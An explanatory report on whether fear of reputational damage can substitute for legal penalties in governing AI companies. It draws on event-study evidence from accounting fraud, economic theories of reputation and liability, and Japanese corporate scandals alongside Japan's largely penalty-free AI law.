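# Whether Corporate Shame Can Replace Legal Enforcement of AI Safety

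## What a reputational sanction is and how its size is measured

When a company harms people, a court or regulator may order it to pay, and the people it deals with may also begin to treat it worse. Customers may buy elsewhere, lenders may charge more, and staff may leave. Economists have tried to measure the cost of this treatment since the early 1980s, in cases that include false advertising, product recalls and air crashes. Many governments have relied on guidelines and voluntary promises to govern companies that build artificial intelligence, and it is unclear whether fear of public disgrace can make these companies behave safely where the law does not compel them. Japan currently faces this question. Its parliament passed an AI law without penalties in May 2025, and its government outlined a bill to add them in November 2026, as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to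 Introduce Penalties*.

In this report, legal enforcement means duties that a state backs with inspections, orders, fines, damages or prosecution. Soft law means guidelines and codes that carry no legal penalty. Naming and shaming falls between the two. An authority publishes the names of companies that break a rule or ignore its advice, and leaves it to the public to respond.

### Shame, sanctions and the people harmed

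A reputational sanction is the loss a company suffers, apart from any fine or damages, because customers, investors, staff or partners treat it worse after learning of misconduct. Corporate shame is the social disgrace that a company's leaders and staff feel, and that they show in apologies and resignations. People often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other. A chief executive can apologize publicly and resign while sales hold steady, and a company whose managers feel no remorse can lose its biggest client. A resignation is therefore poor evidence of a financial loss, and a fall in share price is poor evidence of shame. The method described below measures only the sanction.

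The size of the sanction also depends on who was harmed. Second-party harm falls on those who deal with the company, such as a customer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice or an investor who bought shares on false accounts. Third-party harm falls on those who have no dealings with it, such as a hospital that criminals break into using somebody else's AI subscription. A wronged customer can leave, but the hospital has no purchase to cancel, so the harm to it costs the company nothing unless customers or investors care about it or a court steps in.

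Reputation is a substitute for law if it prevents the harm with no legal penalty available, which is a demanding test, and a complement if each makes the other work better. A contributor to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), Columbia Law School's forum on corporate law, argued that they are complements, and that opponents of legal intervention underestimate how much it helps the market discipline itself. The contributor gave the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share market and often lets defendants settle without admitting or denying the allegations. Such a settlement may suit both sides, but outsiders learn too little from it to judge the company. On this view, lawsuits are useful partly because they bring out the facts that customers and investors need before they can punish a company.

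### How an event study works

A company's reputation isn't traded separately, so economists infer reputational losses from the company's share price. A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn in future. If they expect customers to leave or lenders to charge more, they pay less for the share today. An event study estimates the cost of a piece of news from how far the share price moves beyond what the overall market's movement predicts. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) is the standard account.

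The researcher starts by identifying the date when investors first learned of the misconduct and choosing a window of days around it. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise keeping the window as short as possible. Each extra day makes it more likely that unrelated news, such as a profit report or a takeover rumour, will affect the result.

Next comes an estimate of what the share would have done anyway. The usual tool is the market model, which the researcher fits to a quiet stretch before the event, for instance the preceding 120 trading days:

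$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on company $i$'s share on day $t$, meaning its percentage gain or loss, and $R_{mt}$ is the return on the market as a whole. The slope $\beta_i$ captures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, $\alpha_i$ is its average drift, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains. The abnormal return on an event day is the actual return minus the one the fitted model predicts:

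$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat{\alpha}_i + \hat{\beta}_i R_{mt})$$

Adding the abnormal returns over the days of the window gives the cumulative abnormal return.

A hypothetical company is worth $10 billion and has a $\beta$ of 1.2 and no drift. On the day a scandal breaks, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 10%. The model predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −8.8%, a loss of $880 million. The next day, the market rises 0.5% and the shares fall 1.4%. The model predicts a gain of 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −2.0%, a loss of $180 million for a company now worth $9 billion. The cumulative abnormal return is −10.8%, and the total abnormal loss is $1.06 billion.

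How far to trust the figure depends on how much the share price normally moves. If its unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation over two days is about 2.8%, and a fall of 10.8% is nearly four times that. A 2% fall over the same two days would be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise.

Part of the $1.06 billion is the fines and damages that investors now expect the company to pay. If those come to $160 million, subtracting them leaves an estimated reputational sanction of $900 million. Nobody observes the sanction directly, so any error in the other figures carries over into this estimate.

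### What accounting fraud cost American companies

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) is the best-known large-scale use of the method. It covers all 585 enforcement actions for false accounting that the SEC and the US Department of Justice began from 1978 through 2002, and follows them to November 2005. Its main calculation uses the 384 companies for which both share prices and accounts were available.

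They simplified the first steps by subtracting the return on an index of all US-listed shares instead of fitting a market model, which amounts to assuming a $\beta$ of 1 for every company. This hardly matters when price falls are so large. The average abnormal return was −25% on the day of the event that first drew the regulator's attention, often the company's own admission of irregularities. An announcement that a company was under investigation brought a further −14% on average, and each later regulatory filing about −7%. Because the average case lasted more than 50 months, they added up abnormal returns only on the days with identifiable news. Over those days the 384 companies lost an average of 38% of their value.

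Accounting fraud needs one more subtraction. When a company has inflated its books, some of the price fall is merely investors returning to the value they would have set had they known the truth. Suppose a company has assets of $100 and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets, or $150. Its managers overstate the assets by $10, and the market value rises to $165. When the lie comes out, the value drops back by $15, and no reputation has been lost in that $15. Karpoff and colleagues call this the readjustment effect. They estimated it by taking each company's largest yearly write-off during the enforcement period and multiplying it by the typical ratio of market value to book value in its industry. The full sum is then:

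$$\text{Reputation loss} = \text{total loss} - (\text{fines} + \text{class-action settlements} + \text{readjustment})$$

Across the 384 companies it came out as follows.

| Part of the loss | Total, $ billion | Per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|
| Readjustment to the true value | 37.4 | $1.00 |
| Fines and class-action settlements | 13.6 | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation | 101.5 | $2.71 |
| Whole loss in share value | 152.5 | $4.08 |

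For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08. Of that additional loss, $0.36 was expected legal penalties and $2.71 was lost reputation (these add up to a cent less because of rounding). The reputational loss was about seven and a half times the legal one.

Karpoff and colleagues tested whether different assumptions would shrink their $2.71 estimate of reputational loss. When they doubled the legal costs to allow for unreported defence costs, reputation still accounted for more than half of the total loss. When they restricted the sample to the 194 companies that survived the process, in case the others had been failing anyway, the estimate rose to $3.83. The readjustment term is less certain. For 47 companies they could estimate it in two ways, from write-offs and from restated earnings, and reputation's share of the loss was 47% with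 one method and 72% with the other. The share is large either way, but the $2.71 is only approximate.

Karpoff and colleagues also count management time spent on an investigation and the cost of new internal controls as reputational losses, though a company would bear some of these even if it kept every customer.

The sample is also close to the best case for reputation, because the investors harmed by false accounts also set the share price. Karpoff and colleagues found modest statistical evidence that the loss was larger for companies that spend on research or whose intangible assets exceed a quarter of the total. These companies, like AI developers, depend more on trust that no contract can spell out. But Karpoff and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reputational losses were unimportant for environmental violations, where the victims are third parties.

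Each of these companies was the target of a federal enforcement action, and even the early admissions that produced the steepest falls came from companies that US law requires to publish audited accounts. The $2.71 therefore measures how much reputation adds when the law already applies, which makes it much better evidence that reputational sanctions can complement legal enforcement than that they can replace it.

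### What a share price leaves out

The method requires a publicly traded share price, which much of the AI industry lacks. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm between 2016 and September 2026. No SEC-registered company was involved in 6,771 of them. OpenAI, which was not in their sample of registered companies, was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

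Very large companies pose the opposite difficulty. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its share price has an unexplained daily movement of 1.5%, ordinary noise is $45 billion a day. A reputational loss of $5 billion, though very large in itself, would be hard to detect within that noise.

Researchers have nonetheless begun to apply event studies to AI. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) covers five US financial companies and reports an average short-term loss of 21% after an AI incident. That is nearly as large as the one-day fall after the first news of accounting fraud in the Karpoff sample. A single company's collapse can produce such an average in a sample of five, so the study is better evidence that the method can be applied to AI incidents than of what they usually cost.

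Even with good data, a share price reaction reflects only the change in what investors expect. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding that prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors may have lowered their valuation of the company earlier, or they may have decided that such incidents do not affect profits. An event study would show a small effect in both cases.

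Investors can also misjudge legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues had to assume that the fines and settlements companies eventually paid were, on average, what investors had expected when the news broke. That seems reasonable for accounting fraud, where investors have decades of cases to go by, but it is a guess for a harm that no court has ruled on. If investors fear a ruinous judgment that never arrives, the researcher subtracts too little for legal penalties and counts the difference as lost reputation.

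The last difficulty, and the most relevant to AI safety, is that an event study measures punishment after discovery, whereas a safety policy needs prevention. Suppose a company keeps a dollar of inflated value if nobody finds out and ends up $3.08 worse off than an honest company if somebody does. If the probability of discovery is $p$, cheating pays on average when $(1-p) > 3.08p$, that is, when $p$ is below about 24.5%. This calculation is crude, since it assumes that managers weigh their shareholders' losses as their own, but it shows how much deterrence depends on the probability of discovery, which share prices don't measure. Karpoff and colleagues estimated that probability roughly, while acknowledging that no solid figure exists. Enforcement actions in their period equalled 40% of the number of companies that restated their accounts, or 80% if half of those restatements were innocent.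 Both counts leave out frauds that never surfaced, so the true rate is probably lower. The managers of these 585 companies falsified their books or let their controls fail even though the penalty was in place.

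## Three answers to whether reputation can replace law

The managers in the Karpoff sample committed fraud despite the penalty, but a study of companies that broke the law cannot show how many others stayed honest for fear of disgrace. Scholars have therefore also turned to theory, which has produced three answers. Some argue that customers and partners can keep a company safe without legal penalties. Others hold that reputation works only where courts and regulators back it. Still others argue that reputation fails for the most serious harms, and that governments must set safety rules in advance. The camps overlap. The economist Steven Shavell wrote the standard analysis of when governments should regulate safety in advance, and some 25 years later he co-wrote one of the best-known arguments for relying more on the market and less on lawsuits.

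### Reputation can replace law

The economic theory comes from *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), in which Klein and Leffler asked how companies would behave if no court enforced any promise about quality. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that customers tell one another everything, so a company that cheats one buyer loses them all.

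Even under these conditions, companies cheat if competition has driven prices down to cost. Suppose a product costs $100 to make well and $80 to make badly, and buyers cannot tell which version they have until they use it. At a price of $100, an honest company earns only the ordinary return it could earn in any other business, so it loses nothing if its customers leave. Selling the bad version brings in an extra $20 a unit. Buyers who understand this refuse to pay more than $80, and the good version disappears from the market.

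A higher price solves the problem. At $110, an honest company earns $10 a unit beyond its costs for as long as buyers return, and a company that cheats gives up that future income for one period of larger profit. Klein and Leffler compare the extra $10 to protection money. Raising the price also makes cheating more profitable, because the cheat collects the higher price on every unit sold before buyers find out, but beyond some point the future income lost grows faster than the profit from cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, some price is high enough to deter cheating unless cheating would let a company expand its output by more than twenty times its honest level.

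These profits attract rivals, who cannot win customers by charging less because buyers take a lower price as a sign of the bad version. The rivals instead spend on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, a luxurious shopfront or an advertising campaign. This spending absorbs the extra profit and serves as collateral that the company forfeits if it cheats. A company might even publicize the large fee it paid a celebrity, so that buyers know how much it has spent on its name and stands to lose.

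In this model buyers always discover the cheating. To apply it to safety, one has to add the chance that they don't. Suppose a company earns a premium of $m$ a year above what it could earn elsewhere, and that it loses this premium for good if the public learns it has cut corners. Income that arrives later is worth less today, so each year's premium shrinks by a discount rate $r$. The value of the trade at risk is:

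$$V = \frac{m}{1+r} + \frac{m}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{m}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{m}{r}$$

Let $S$ be the saving from cutting corners and $p$ the chance of exposure. The company gains $S$ and expects to lose $pV$. If its managers care only about money, it stays safe when:

$$pV > S$$

A premium of $1 billion a year at a discount rate of 10% is worth $10 billion. If cutting corners saves $2 billion, the company stays safe only if exposure is more than 20% likely. At 25% it expects to lose $2.5 billion and stays safe, and at 10% it expects to lose $1 billion and cuts the corner. If the saving were more than $10 billion, it would cut the corner even if exposure were certain. The threshold is the same for a company that saves $2 billion every year and faces the risk again each time. With a 20% yearly chance of exposure, its expected income is worth $11 billion, counting the current year, the same as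 the safe company's.

The premium works only if the company has a future. If everyone knew the date on which a company would stop trading, it would have nothing to lose in its final year. Customers would foresee this and refuse to pay the premium that year, which would remove the company's reason to be honest the year before, and so on back to the present. Klein and Leffler argue that an uncertain end date can prevent this.

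They don't claim that reputation is always the best arrangement. They think contracts with legal penalties may cost less where an outsider can check quality cheaply, and government standards may do better where contracts are expensive to write and the profit from cheating is large. In a survey of research on contracts that leave important things unspecified, MacLeod similarly concluded that the efficiency of the repeat-purchase mechanism depends heavily on what people are buying, and that better law would raise total output in many situations.

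Customers often do leave in large numbers after a product harms people. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, use examples of this to argue that lawsuits by injured customers add little to the safety of many widely sold products. The painkiller Tylenol fell from 35% of its market to 5% in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales in 1996, after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Customers also reward safety, and Volvo has been able to charge more for its cars because of its safety record. The pressure should be greatest on large sellers, which have the most sales to lose and attract the most press attention.

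Lawsuits, by contrast, looked expensive and weak at preventing accidents. Makers of small aircraft spent about nine times as much on liability and legal defence in the 1980s as in the 1970s, and researchers found no fall in the rate of fatal accidents that they could link to the extra spending. For every dollar that victims of product accidents received through the courts, the two sides together spent more than a dollar on legal expenses.

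Polinsky and Shavell compare a world with product liability lawsuits to one without them, and in both worlds regulators test drugs, order recalls and investigate plane crashes. They would therefore remove only one part of legal enforcement. They also concede that customers respond weakly when a harm is small, rare, concealed, hard to trace or slow to appear. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky 2010) attacked their article. A rejoinder by Polinsky and Shavell (2010) quotes it as attributing to the article a claim against "any and all tort liability" to consumers of widely sold products. The article itself concludes that the case for liability is weak where market forces and regulation are both strong.

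Tylenol also shows that customers come back. After its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons for free Tylenol, the brand's market share recovered to 24% by December 1982. The condition above assumes that exposure costs a company its whole premium. If a company permanently lost only 11 points of a 35-point share, and its premium fell in proportion, it would lose about $3.1 billion instead of $10 billion. The chance of exposure would then have to exceed 64% to deter it from saving $2 billion. A company that had knowingly caused the deaths might have recovered less, but the example suggests that a 20% threshold is optimistic.

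John Haley, an American scholar of Japanese law, extended the argument from markets to a whole legal system in *Sheathing the Sword of Justice in Japan* (1982). In his account, Japan's laws resembled those of the West, but its courts and officials had few means of enforcing them. Judges could not jail people for defying court orders, regulators depended on criminal prosecutions that prosecutors rarely brought, and there were too few judges to meet demand. Informal penalties filled the gap, and Haley considered damage to reputation the most persuasive.

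In his account, weak courts make reputation more valuable. A lender who cannot recover a debt in court lends only to people with a record of repaying, so nobody can do business without a good reputation. The financial clearing house barred every bank from dealing with a business that defaulted twice on its promissory notes, which made those notes almost as secure as cash. People in Japan also routinely needed a guarantor for a job, a lease or a loan. Few people would ever enforce the guarantee in court, but the guarantor would lose face if the other person misbehaved, and so had a reason to keep them in line.

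Ostracism works differently from the price premium. Klein and Leffler's company loses income when its customers leave, while a member of one of Haley's groups loses standing in a community he cannot do without. Haley therefore thought ostracism would fail in a mobile society, where someone expelled from one group can easily join another. He also expected stronger courts to erode the social structure that gives informal penalties their force. If so, a government that adds legal penalties may weaken shame.

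Supporters of Japan's AI policy make a related case for companies. Hiroki Habuka helped design that policy as an economy ministry official and now heads an association of nearly 100 companies concerned with AI governance. In *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), an interview with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he argued that regulation cannot keep pace with the technology, so officials should issue guidance without legal force and keep updating it. He added that Japanese companies follow government guidance so readily that one report warned of a chilling effect if binding rules replaced it.

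Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University makes the most direct claim about shame, writing in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025) that companies "fear reputational harm far more than legal penalties" because they recognize that they need public trust to survive. She adds that the government invites leading companies onto the commissions that write the guidelines, which commits them in advance to the result. The CSIS white paper *Norms in New Technological Domains* also attributes the success of soft law in Japan to a business culture that accepts such norms, but notes that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies and that people with malicious intent ignore them.

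These judgments come from people who know the policy well, and Habuka helped make it, but none of them measures how much companies fear disgrace. They are also about Japanese companies, so it is unclear whether the same guidelines would restrain a foreign developer whose main customers, investors and staff live elsewhere.

### Reputation needs law behind it

Customers can respond only to what they know, and much of what they know about corporate misconduct comes from legal proceedings. The legal scholar Roy Shapira develops this point in *Law and Reputation* (2020). An accident alone seldom shows whether a company was careless or unlucky. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents, regulators and judges record what managers knew and when, and journalists draw on this material. In Shapira's view, a case that ends in a small fine can still change behaviour because it gives customers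 and investors facts to act on. A settlement without an admission, of the kind the CLS Blue Sky Blog contributor criticized, provides few such facts.

In the earlier example, suppose that only one careless company in ten is exposed without the help of a court or an inspector. By cutting the corner, the company expects to lose $1 billion and save $2 billion, so it does. If investigations raise the chance of exposure to 25%, it expects to lose $2.5 billion and stays safe, even without a fine.

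Investigations also protect careful companies. US sales of Audi cars fell by 69% in the 1980s after reports that the cars accelerated suddenly, and a US study blamed drivers. If customers abandon careful companies as well as careless ones, a company gains less by being careful. Let $q$ be the chance that a careful company takes the blame for something it did not do. The condition for staying safe becomes:

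$$(p - q)V > S$$

If a careless company has a 25% chance of losing its trade and a careful one has a 10% chance, carelessness adds only $1.5 billion to the expected loss. The company therefore cuts the corner to save $2 billion. This means that clearing innocent companies in court deters carelessness as much as exposing guilty ones.

There is some evidence that people use courts in this way. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2022) examined lawsuits by people whom Japanese communities had ostracized. Most of these plaintiffs had not offended anyone. Their neighbours had used ostracism to extort property, hide wrongdoing by the whole community or harass rivals. The victims typically sued so that a court would publicly certify that they had behaved properly. They wanted a reliable finding of fact more than state coercion.

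Some scholars who stress reputation acknowledge that it can depend on courts to expose misconduct. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a lawsuit may be the first thing to draw attention to a drug's side effects, and that it can then reduce sales and prompt regulators to act. Haley goes further in his work on Japan, which he chose as the model of law without sanctions. He observed that a Japanese group protecting its good name condemns the loss of reputation rather than the misdeed, so members may break the law freely as long as the group keeps up appearances. He expected lawsuits, and especially prosecutions, to change this by making violations public.

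Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave another reason for combining the two in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, regulators try to persuade. If a company ignores them, they send a warning, then seek civil penalties, then prosecute, and at the top they suspend or revoke its licence. Regulators do most of their work at the base because persuasion is cheap and preserves the goodwill of companies that want to comply. It succeeds because companies know that tougher measures may follow. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that punishing first breeds resistance, but that companies take advantage of a regulator who can only persuade.

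A fine must be very large if exposure is rare. With a 10% chance of exposure, the company in the example would give up a $2 billion saving only if it faced a total loss of more than $20 billion, so the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. Inspections that raised the chance of exposure to just above 20% would have the same effect without a fine. This is one reason to think the investigators at the middle of the pyramid matter as much as the penalties at the top.

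Japan's approach to AI is closer to the base of such a pyramid than to a system without penalties. Yoshinaga writes that companies follow guidelines partly because they could lose government support or face stricter regulation later if they refuse. In the CSIS interview, Habuka said that Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, told parliament that the government would issue guidance first and take stricter measures if necessary. Habuka also said that following the guidance can reduce a company's risk in a civil suit, and that regulators enforce existing laws, such as the privacy law, whether or not a breach involves AI.

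Money can also motivate companies to comply. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie cite the agriculture ministry's guidelines on contracts for AI and data. The guidelines have no legal force, but when farmers buy smart farming equipment with a government subsidy, the service contract has to follow them. A supplier may comply to protect its reputation or simply to make the sale.

Johnson (1993), in *Authority with Power*, raised the general form of this problem in a review of a later book by Haley, which argued that the Japanese state has authority but little power to coerce. Businesses may anticipate what officials want and what would happen if they refused, and adjust before anyone issues a threat. Officials then have no reason to act, and their inaction looks like weakness. Johnson took an example from the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer and the political scientist Frances Rosenbluth. Japan's ruling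 party usually left its bureaucrats alone, which would look the same to an observer whether the bureaucrats were independent or already did what the party wanted.

In *A Response to Johnson*, Haley called these criticisms important but understood the main one to be that he had exaggerated how distinctive Japan is. However, in any country, a list of companies that obeyed a guideline cannot show that they feared shame, because companies that feared a future law would have obeyed it too. Only cases in which officials clearly could not escalate can separate the two motives.

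Haley's prediction that stronger courts erode informal penalties remains the most serious challenge to the claim that law and reputation strengthen each other. It is more plausible for the groups he had in mind than for a company's customers. People who can turn to a court depend less on a patron or a village, which then has less power to punish them. But a regulator's power to fine a car manufacturer gives drivers little obvious reason to care less about dangerous cars.

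### Reputation cannot do the job

Shavell's earlier *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compared liability, which makes a company pay after it causes harm, with regulation, which sets rules it must follow beforehand. Liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company owns, because it gives a company with $1 billion of assets no more reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster than a $1 billion one. It also works badly when victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because each has lost too little, years have passed, or nobody can tell which company was responsible.

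Shavell also considered who understands the risk. A company usually knows more about its own activities than officials do, which is a reason to let it choose its precautions and make it pay if they fail. He made an exception for risks that take special expertise or costly research to understand, because a regulator may know more about these than a company with little reason to investigate them. His last factor was administrative cost, which favours lawsuits because they arise only after harm, while inspectors must visit safe companies as well as dangerous ones.

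He was writing about lawsuits, but his objections also apply to reputation, because reputational sanctions also come after the harm. In some respects they are weaker than lawsuits. Damages can take everything a company owns, while a company that loses its customers loses only the value of their future business and keeps any assets it can sell. A court can also order a company to reveal what it knew about a danger, but customers cannot. A company that alone understands the risks of its product can therefore hide them from the people whose reaction is supposed to discipline it.

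Reputation is weaker still when the victims are strangers, because they have no purchases to cancel. Polinsky and Shavell, the best-known sceptics of product lawsuits, note that Exxon's revenue rose in the quarter after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. They conclude that the case for legal liability is stronger when a company harms strangers than when it harms customers.

Their reasoning assumes that customers don't care what happens to other people. Some customers, investors and employees do care. But in the example, if one customer in ten would leave over harm to strangers, exposure would cost the company $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and even certain exposure would not deter it from saving $2 billion. For a 50% chance of exposure to deter it, more than four customers in ten would have to be willing to leave.

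The CSIS white paper adds that people who use AI maliciously have no reputation to protect, so guidelines cannot restrain them. A developer's reputation helps only if customers blame the developer for what these people do with its product.

None of this proves that rules set in advance would work better. Regulators have limited knowledge and small budgets, and the companies they oversee may capture them, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge. One study they cite predicted that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's safety regulations would have little effect. Ignorance can also make several safeguards fail at once. If customers fail to see the value of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones, regulators and courts may miss it for the same reason.

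Regulators are especially likely to lack knowledge about a new technology. Habuka's objection that rules cannot keep pace with AI is strongest against detailed rules about how to build it, and CSIS reports that AI expertise in the Japanese government is scarce outside two ministries. A poorly informed regulator may require expensive precautions that do little, or deter useful products. But this doesn't strengthen the case for relying on reputation, because if regulators know too little to write a good rule, customers probably know too little to judge whether a company has been careful.

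Shavell concluded that societies should use liability and regulation together, in proportions that depend on the risk. His argument against relying on penalties after the event therefore applies only to certain harms. It does not rule out that reputation could protect a solvent company's customers from a defect that quickly becomes apparent.

### What the evidence has to decide

According to all three theories, customers can discipline a company that sells them something visibly dangerous, but reputation has little influence over a company that has nothing to lose. The theories differ on five points.

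Haley's and Shapira's views lead to opposite predictions about countries where the law is weak. If Haley is right that weak courts make a good name more valuable, a scandal should cost a company a lot even when the fine is small. If Shapira is right that reputation depends on facts from courts and regulators, fewer scandals should surface and customers should react less to them. Sales, share prices and, above all, later misconduct are better evidence of who is right than apologies and resignations.

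It is also unclear whether shame works without a penalty behind it. Given Johnson's objection, a useful test needs an authority that publicly names companies but has no power to do more and no realistic prospect of gaining it. If companies change their behavior under those conditions, fear of a later law cannot be the reason.

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers can always switch to another seller. But if a company has no close competitor, angry customers may keep buying, in which case the $10 billion in the example is not at risk, however likely exposure is. Shame might still affect the people who run such a company, since they have to live among their critics, but it would not necessarily change what they do about safety.

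When a company harms strangers, the disagreement is about how many of its customers, investors and employees will act on the victims' behalf. Event studies can address this by comparing companies that harmed their customers with companies that harmed strangers. If the reputational loss is close to zero when the victims are strangers, the deterrence has come from law.

Late harm is the hardest to study because the evidence takes as long to appear as the harm does. Polinsky and Shavell already accept that customers respond weakly to it. The remaining dispute is whether a company that expects to be in business for decades, and depends heavily on its reputation, will guard against a danger that may not appear until its present managers have left.

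## Whether shame disciplines Japanese companies when legal penalties are light

Haley expected reputation to matter most where courts are weak, and his example was Japan, so Japanese companies are a natural first test of whether shame can replace law. Many people assume it can, because they think of Japan as a country where shame governs behaviour. That belief owes much to *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword*, a 1946 book by the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict.

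### The shame-culture debate

Benedict thought American society relied mainly on guilt and Japanese society mainly on shame. In a culture that relies on guilt, people absorb absolute moral standards and suffer when they break them, even if nobody else knows, while in one that relies on shame they respond to other people's criticism.

*Guilt and Shame* (Numata, 1977) summarizes her view that people in a shame culture need not be troubled by bad behaviour that stays secret, and that confessing brings them no relief. If companies worked this way, fear of disgrace would give managers as much reason to hide whatever went wrong as to behave well in public.

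Scholars have objected to Benedict's theory since it appeared. Numata reports that historians found mistakes and thin data in her book, that critics called it static, and that R. P. Dore rejected the division into two types of culture. The Japanese sociologist Sakuta argued in 1967 that Benedict had described only public shame. According to *Shame And Social Phobia* (Okano, 1994), Sakuta held that Japanese people also feel private shame when they fall short in their own eyes, and that this restrains them much as guilt does. On that view, an engineer who falsifies a safety test may feel ashamed even if nobody finds out.

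Okano, a psychiatrist who had practised in both countries, added that Japanese society encourages people to display shame, and that they can do so without feeling it. An executive who bows deeply at a press conference may be ashamed or may only be following convention, and the audience cannot tell which.

The legal scholar Mark West looked for explanations that don't depend on feelings of shame, and Adut's review of *Secrets, Sex, and Spectacle*, West's 2006 book comparing scandals in Japan and the United States, describes several. In Japan, truth alone is no defence against a defamation claim, and the plaintiff need not prove malice or economic loss. These rules protect prominent people, but courts award low damages, so some publications print the accusations anyway. Reporters for the leading newspapers and broadcasters work through exclusive press clubs, depend on the country's elite for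 access and tend to avoid scandal, while weekly magazines pursue it eagerly. West also pointed to weak protection for whistleblowers and lax enforcement against white-collar crime.

Organizations often choose which member will apologize, and the apology frequently serves the group, so the person who bows may have had little to do with the misconduct. Adut thought West had exaggerated the contrast between Japan and America, since American scandals also damage the groups around the offender, and those groups' reactions determine how a scandal develops. But if West is even partly right, the strength of shame in Japan depends on what magazines are willing to print and which cases prosecutors pursue, both of which a government can change.

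### What a scandal costs a Japanese company

*Reputational Penalties in Japan* (Tanimura and Okamoto, 2013) provides the most direct support for Haley's prediction. It found statistically significant share price losses when Japanese businesses became involved in scandals. The average abnormal fall was larger than those found in American studies. Tanimura and Okamoto argued that expected fines and damages explain almost none of the losses, because legal and regulatory penalties in Japan are "negligible", so they treated the losses as convincing evidence of how much reputation matters.

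Share prices also fell significantly when it wasn't obvious that the company had broken a written or implied promise to the people it harmed. This is surprising if only cheated customers and investors punish a company, and it suggests that reputational sanctions in Japan may apply to some harms that a simple theory of repeat purchases doesn't predict.

Even when fines are small, a large fall in share price is weaker evidence of reputational loss than it looks, because prices can fall for other reasons. Shares in the camera and endoscope maker Olympus closed at 2,482 yen on October 13, 2011, the day before the company dismissed its chief executive, Michael Woodford, who had been asking about suspicious acquisitions. About a week later they were at 1,231 yen, according to Frendy and Hu's *Japanese Stock Market Reaction to the Announcements of News Affecting Auditors' Reputation*. Olympus had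 been hiding investment losses since the 1990s, so some of the fall probably came from investors correcting their estimate of what the company owned. Karpoff and colleagues would have subtracted that part as readjustment. Recalls and halted production can also lower a share price, because they cost the company money regardless of its reputation.

Selective reporting could also distort the comparison with the United States. If defamation law and press clubs keep minor scandals out of the Japanese news, the ones that surface will be worse on average. Japanese share prices would then fall further per scandal even if Japanese investors were no more sensitive to disgrace than American ones.

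Japanese auditors offer a cleaner comparison. Clients may value an auditor both for its reputation and for the money it could pay if someone sues, and in the United States the two are hard to separate. In Japan, auditors' legal liability was "essentially non-existent", according to *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, Skinner and Srinivasan's study of the audit firm ChuoAoyama. Clients left ChuoAoyama after it failed to stop an accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo, and the firm later closed. An earlier study cited by Frendy and Hu also found a negative share price reaction, which it attributed to investors' low opinion of ChuoAoyama's audits.

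Frendy and Hu looked for the same reaction after the Olympus fraud. They studied 810 companies on the main section of the Tokyo exchange and found that bad news about Olympus's auditors, the Japanese affiliates of Ernst & Young and KPMG, had no detectable effect on the companies those firms audited. One possible explanation is that Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama for two months in 2006, whereas the early news about Olympus's auditors consisted largely of allegations. That fits Shapira's view that people wait for an official finding before they punish. Another possibility is that investors thought Olympus had deceived its auditors. With only two cases, either explanation could be right.

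A much larger study of what happens after scandals had less encouraging results. In *When scandal doesn't hurt enough*, Akimov, Morita and Omura summarize research on 895 scandals at 319 Japanese companies between 1995 and 2018, an average of nearly three per company. Profitability fell promptly after a scandal, relative to both assets and shareholders' capital, which they attribute to customers who stop buying or reconsider the relationship. However, the fall became smaller with each further scandal.

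Later scandals may do a company less harm because the public loses interest, customers have few alternatives, or people come to regard misconduct as normal. The customers who cared most may also have already left. In any of these cases, a company that has had two scandals has less to fear from a third, whereas courts usually punish repeat offenders more severely.

Akimov and colleagues estimated the implied cost of capital, the yearly return that shareholders require for holding a company's shares. It did not rise much after an isolated scandal, but it did when several came close together, presumably because investors began to suspect a problem with the company's management.

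This conflicts less with Tanimura and Okamoto than it first appears, because a share price depends on both the profits investors expect and the return they require. If investors expect customers to leave for a while, the price falls even if the required return stays the same. But a temporary loss deters much less than a permanent one. If the company in the earlier example lost its $1 billion premium for only two years, exposure would cost it about $1.7 billion instead of $10 billion, too little to deter it from saving $2 billion.

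Akimov and colleagues also suggest that Japanese companies' financing protects them from shareholders' displeasure. Many borrow heavily and raise relatively little money from shareholders. Suppose a company raises 40% of its funds from shareholders and 60% from lenders, and a run of scandals leads shareholders to require a return of 10% a year instead of 8%. Its overall cost of funds rises by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with two points for a company funded entirely by shareholders.

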